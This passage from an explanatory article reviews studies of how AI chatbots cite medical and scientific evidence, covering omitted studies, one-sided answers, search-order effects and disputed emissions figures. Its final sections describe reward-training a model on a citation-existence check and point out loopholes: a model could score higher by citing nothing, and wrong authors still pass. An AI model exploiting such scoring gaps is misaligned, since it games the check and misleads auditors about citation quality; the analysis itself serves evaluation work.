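No database field shows whether a study suits a particular patient. In June and July 2025, Benjamin and colleagues had 11 clinicians in six countries put standard cases to OpenEvidence and state where they worked. The clinicians generally considered the references appropriate to the cases, but most references came from the United States and none came from the poorer countries the article calls the Global South. When asked about a feverish child in Kenya, the tool did not mention malaria.

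The study was small, the researchers rated the answers themselves, and only one of the researchers worked in Kenya. But the malaria case shows how an answer can fail without any false statement or bad reference. The list of likely causes left out malaria, which a doctor in Nairobi would notice but a doctor in Houston might not.

In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' references with the studies that Cochrane reviewers had considered for 20 recent reviews of medical treatments. The chatbots cited 143 studies that the reviewers had excluded as unsuitable. The reviewers had excluded 37 of these because of their design, such as a lack of random assignment to treatments, and 25 because of their participants.

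The chatbots' questions were broader than the reviews' criteria, so a study that the reviews excluded could still be relevant and reasonable to cite. But a reader who sees it cited in the same way as a large randomised trial may not realise that it is much weaker evidence.

### Leaving out contrary evidence

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how much of the evidence the chatbots found. In July 2026 they asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search, to find individual studies on each review's question. They wrote each prompt as if it came from a patient, a clinician or a researcher, and ran every version four times, which gave 720 answers.

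| Model | Studies per answer | Share of Cochrane's included studies found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17.3% |

The average answer covered 39.2% of the studies that Cochrane had included. The team matched about 7,700 citations to a study and could not trace 23, all from Claude, to any publication. An existence check would therefore have passed more than 99% of the citations without detecting the missing studies.

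Much of the difference between models comes from the length of their lists. The reviews included 22 studies on average, so an answer that names four cannot cover most of them. The prompt also didn't ask for every study, and a short list of the best trials may be more useful to a patient than a complete one.

The chatbots were more likely to omit smaller studies. Each doubling of a study's number of participants was associated with 50% higher odds that at least one answer cited it, after Liu and colleagues adjusted for the study's age, citation rate and free availability. Favouring large trials is often sensible because their results are more precise, but it could hide a rare side effect or a group of patients that only small trials have covered. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the missing studies would have changed the chatbots' conclusions.

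The models also did not always cite the same studies when given the same prompt twice. On average, only 56% of the Cochrane-included studies that Gemini cited across its two answers appeared in both, compared with 80% for GPT-5.5.

An answer can cite real sources that support each of its claims and still reach the wrong conclusion if those sources don't represent the evidence as a whole. Suppose ten equally good studies have tested a treatment. Four favour it and score +1 each, and six oppose it and score −1 each. The average is −0.2, slightly against the treatment. If an answer cites three of the favourable studies and one of the others, its sources average +0.5, in favour of the treatment.

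Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, used scores like these to measure how a research agent's early findings affect its later search. On 36 disputed questions, they gave a public agent the same documents in two orders, one with the supporting documents first and the other with the opposing documents first. After the agent had read two documents, the average score of what it had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders, on a scale from −1 to +1. Each pair of searches began with the same query, but by the fourth round 64% of the pairs were using different queries.

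The team then estimated the average score of all the documents from the few the agent had read. Its method predicts a score for every document, then adjusts the average using the scores of the documents read and how likely the agent was to choose each one. This reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. Most of the gain came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 without the adjustment. The method needs a complete list of documents and a record of the agent's selection probabilities, which outside auditors of commercial products rarely have.

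*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test. An answer to a debate question counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for the position in the question and one against it. By this measure, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, compared with 63.1% from YouChat and 94.8% from Copilot.

This test is easy to run but crude. An answer can pass by adding one brief objection at the end of a long argument, but it fails if it correctly reports that all the good evidence is on one side. If a recent systematic review exists, an auditor can do better by checking whether the studies cited in the answer favor the same conclusion as the full set in the review.

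### When the field has no agreed answer

Even a complete set of sources sometimes does not settle a question. Donaldson and colleagues mention bioenergy estimates that range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. A negative figure means that the system takes up more greenhouse gas than it releases, so the estimates differ on whether bioenergy adds to emissions.

Besides setting the system's boundaries, analysts have to decide what to assume about soil carbon. In many life cycle assessments, they also have to divide emissions between products of the same process, such as fuel and animal feed. Analysts who make different but defensible choices can get very different results.

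Suppose one model's answer puts a biofuel's emissions at 20 grams per megajoule, another's puts them at 120, and each cites a real study that gives its figure. Both answers pass the existence check and the support test. To mark one of them false, a grader would have to choose the method for calculating emissions on the model's behalf, but accepting any figure between 20 and 120 would be no better.

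Donaldson and colleagues add that life cycle assessment has no widely accepted way to settle disagreements between experts. Many products have only a few studies, or none. A correct answer can therefore differ from a benchmark's reference figure.

An auditor can check whether the answer gives readers what they need to interpret a figure. "This fuel emits 20 grams" presents one result as a fact, while "A study that left out changes in soil carbon estimated 20 grams" lets readers verify the claim and see why another study might produce a different estimate. If the answer leaves out the method, the auditor can mark the citation as supported and the claim as disputed.

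### Training a model to pass the check

Existence checks are automatic, so developers can also use them to train models. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford student project, used this method on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that answered closed-book. A program looked for each reference in Crossref and OpenAlex, and the score was

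R = (V − 2I) / N − 0.1 × k / S

Here V is the number of references that passed, I the number that failed and N the total. The last term is a small penalty for sentences without a citation, where k is the number of such sentences and S the total number of sentences. An answer with no references scored −1.

Goyal trained the model on questions about COVID-19, then tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of hallucinated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of references per answer hardly changed, and the score improved on 30 of the 40 questions, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. The gain may be slightly overstated, because 76.7% comes from the training stage that did best on the test questions. At later stages the rate was between 77.8% and 79.7%. A model from the same family with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many, did better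 without this training, at 68.5%.

Goyal did not measure whether the references were relevant or supported the claims. In one discouraging example, a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The score also fell most on this question, so the loss of relevance did not come with more references that exist.

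Training also reduced the share of references with a DOI from 54% to 14%, probably because a reference could fail if its DOI led to a different paper. Leaving out an invented DOI is an improvement, but it also removes a clue an auditor could have used to spot a bad reference.

The scoring rule has two weaknesses that a model might learn to exploit with more training. If a share h of an answer's references fail, the first part of the score is 1 − 3h. This falls below −1 when more than two-thirds fail, so an answer with no references would score higher. The trained model's average score was still −1.31, so it could have done better by citing nothing, although it did not learn to.

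The second weakness is that, as in Naser's audit, the matching program passes any reference with a real title and the right year, even if the listed authors are wrong. Goyal reports no false passes in a test on 47 references, but at most 12 of these were fabricated, which is too few to show that false passes are rare.

### The case for a cheap first check

Existence checks are still useful because they save people from checking whether a nonexistent reference supports the claim. For Goyal's trained model, the program would remove about three-quarters of the references before an expert read anything. It would also remove some real ones, since it wrongly rejected about 8% of real references in the 47-reference test.

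The saving depends on how often the model fabricates. In Liu and colleagues' study, the same filter would have removed about one citation in 300, leaving almost all the work to the reader. An auditor of a system with search should therefore spend less of the budget on existence and more on the later checks:

1. Look up each reference and record whether it exists.
2. Use the same record to check for a retraction and note the publication date.
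3. Test whether the source supports the claim.
4. For claims that could change a decision, ask a specialist whether the source fits the reader's situation and what evidence is missing.

The first two steps take little enough effort to run on every reference. The fourth takes a lot of work, but it is the most likely to catch advice like OpenEvidence's hormone recommendation. If a developer has trained the model on the first check, a good result on it may mean only that the training worked, so the auditor should rely on checks that the training did not use.
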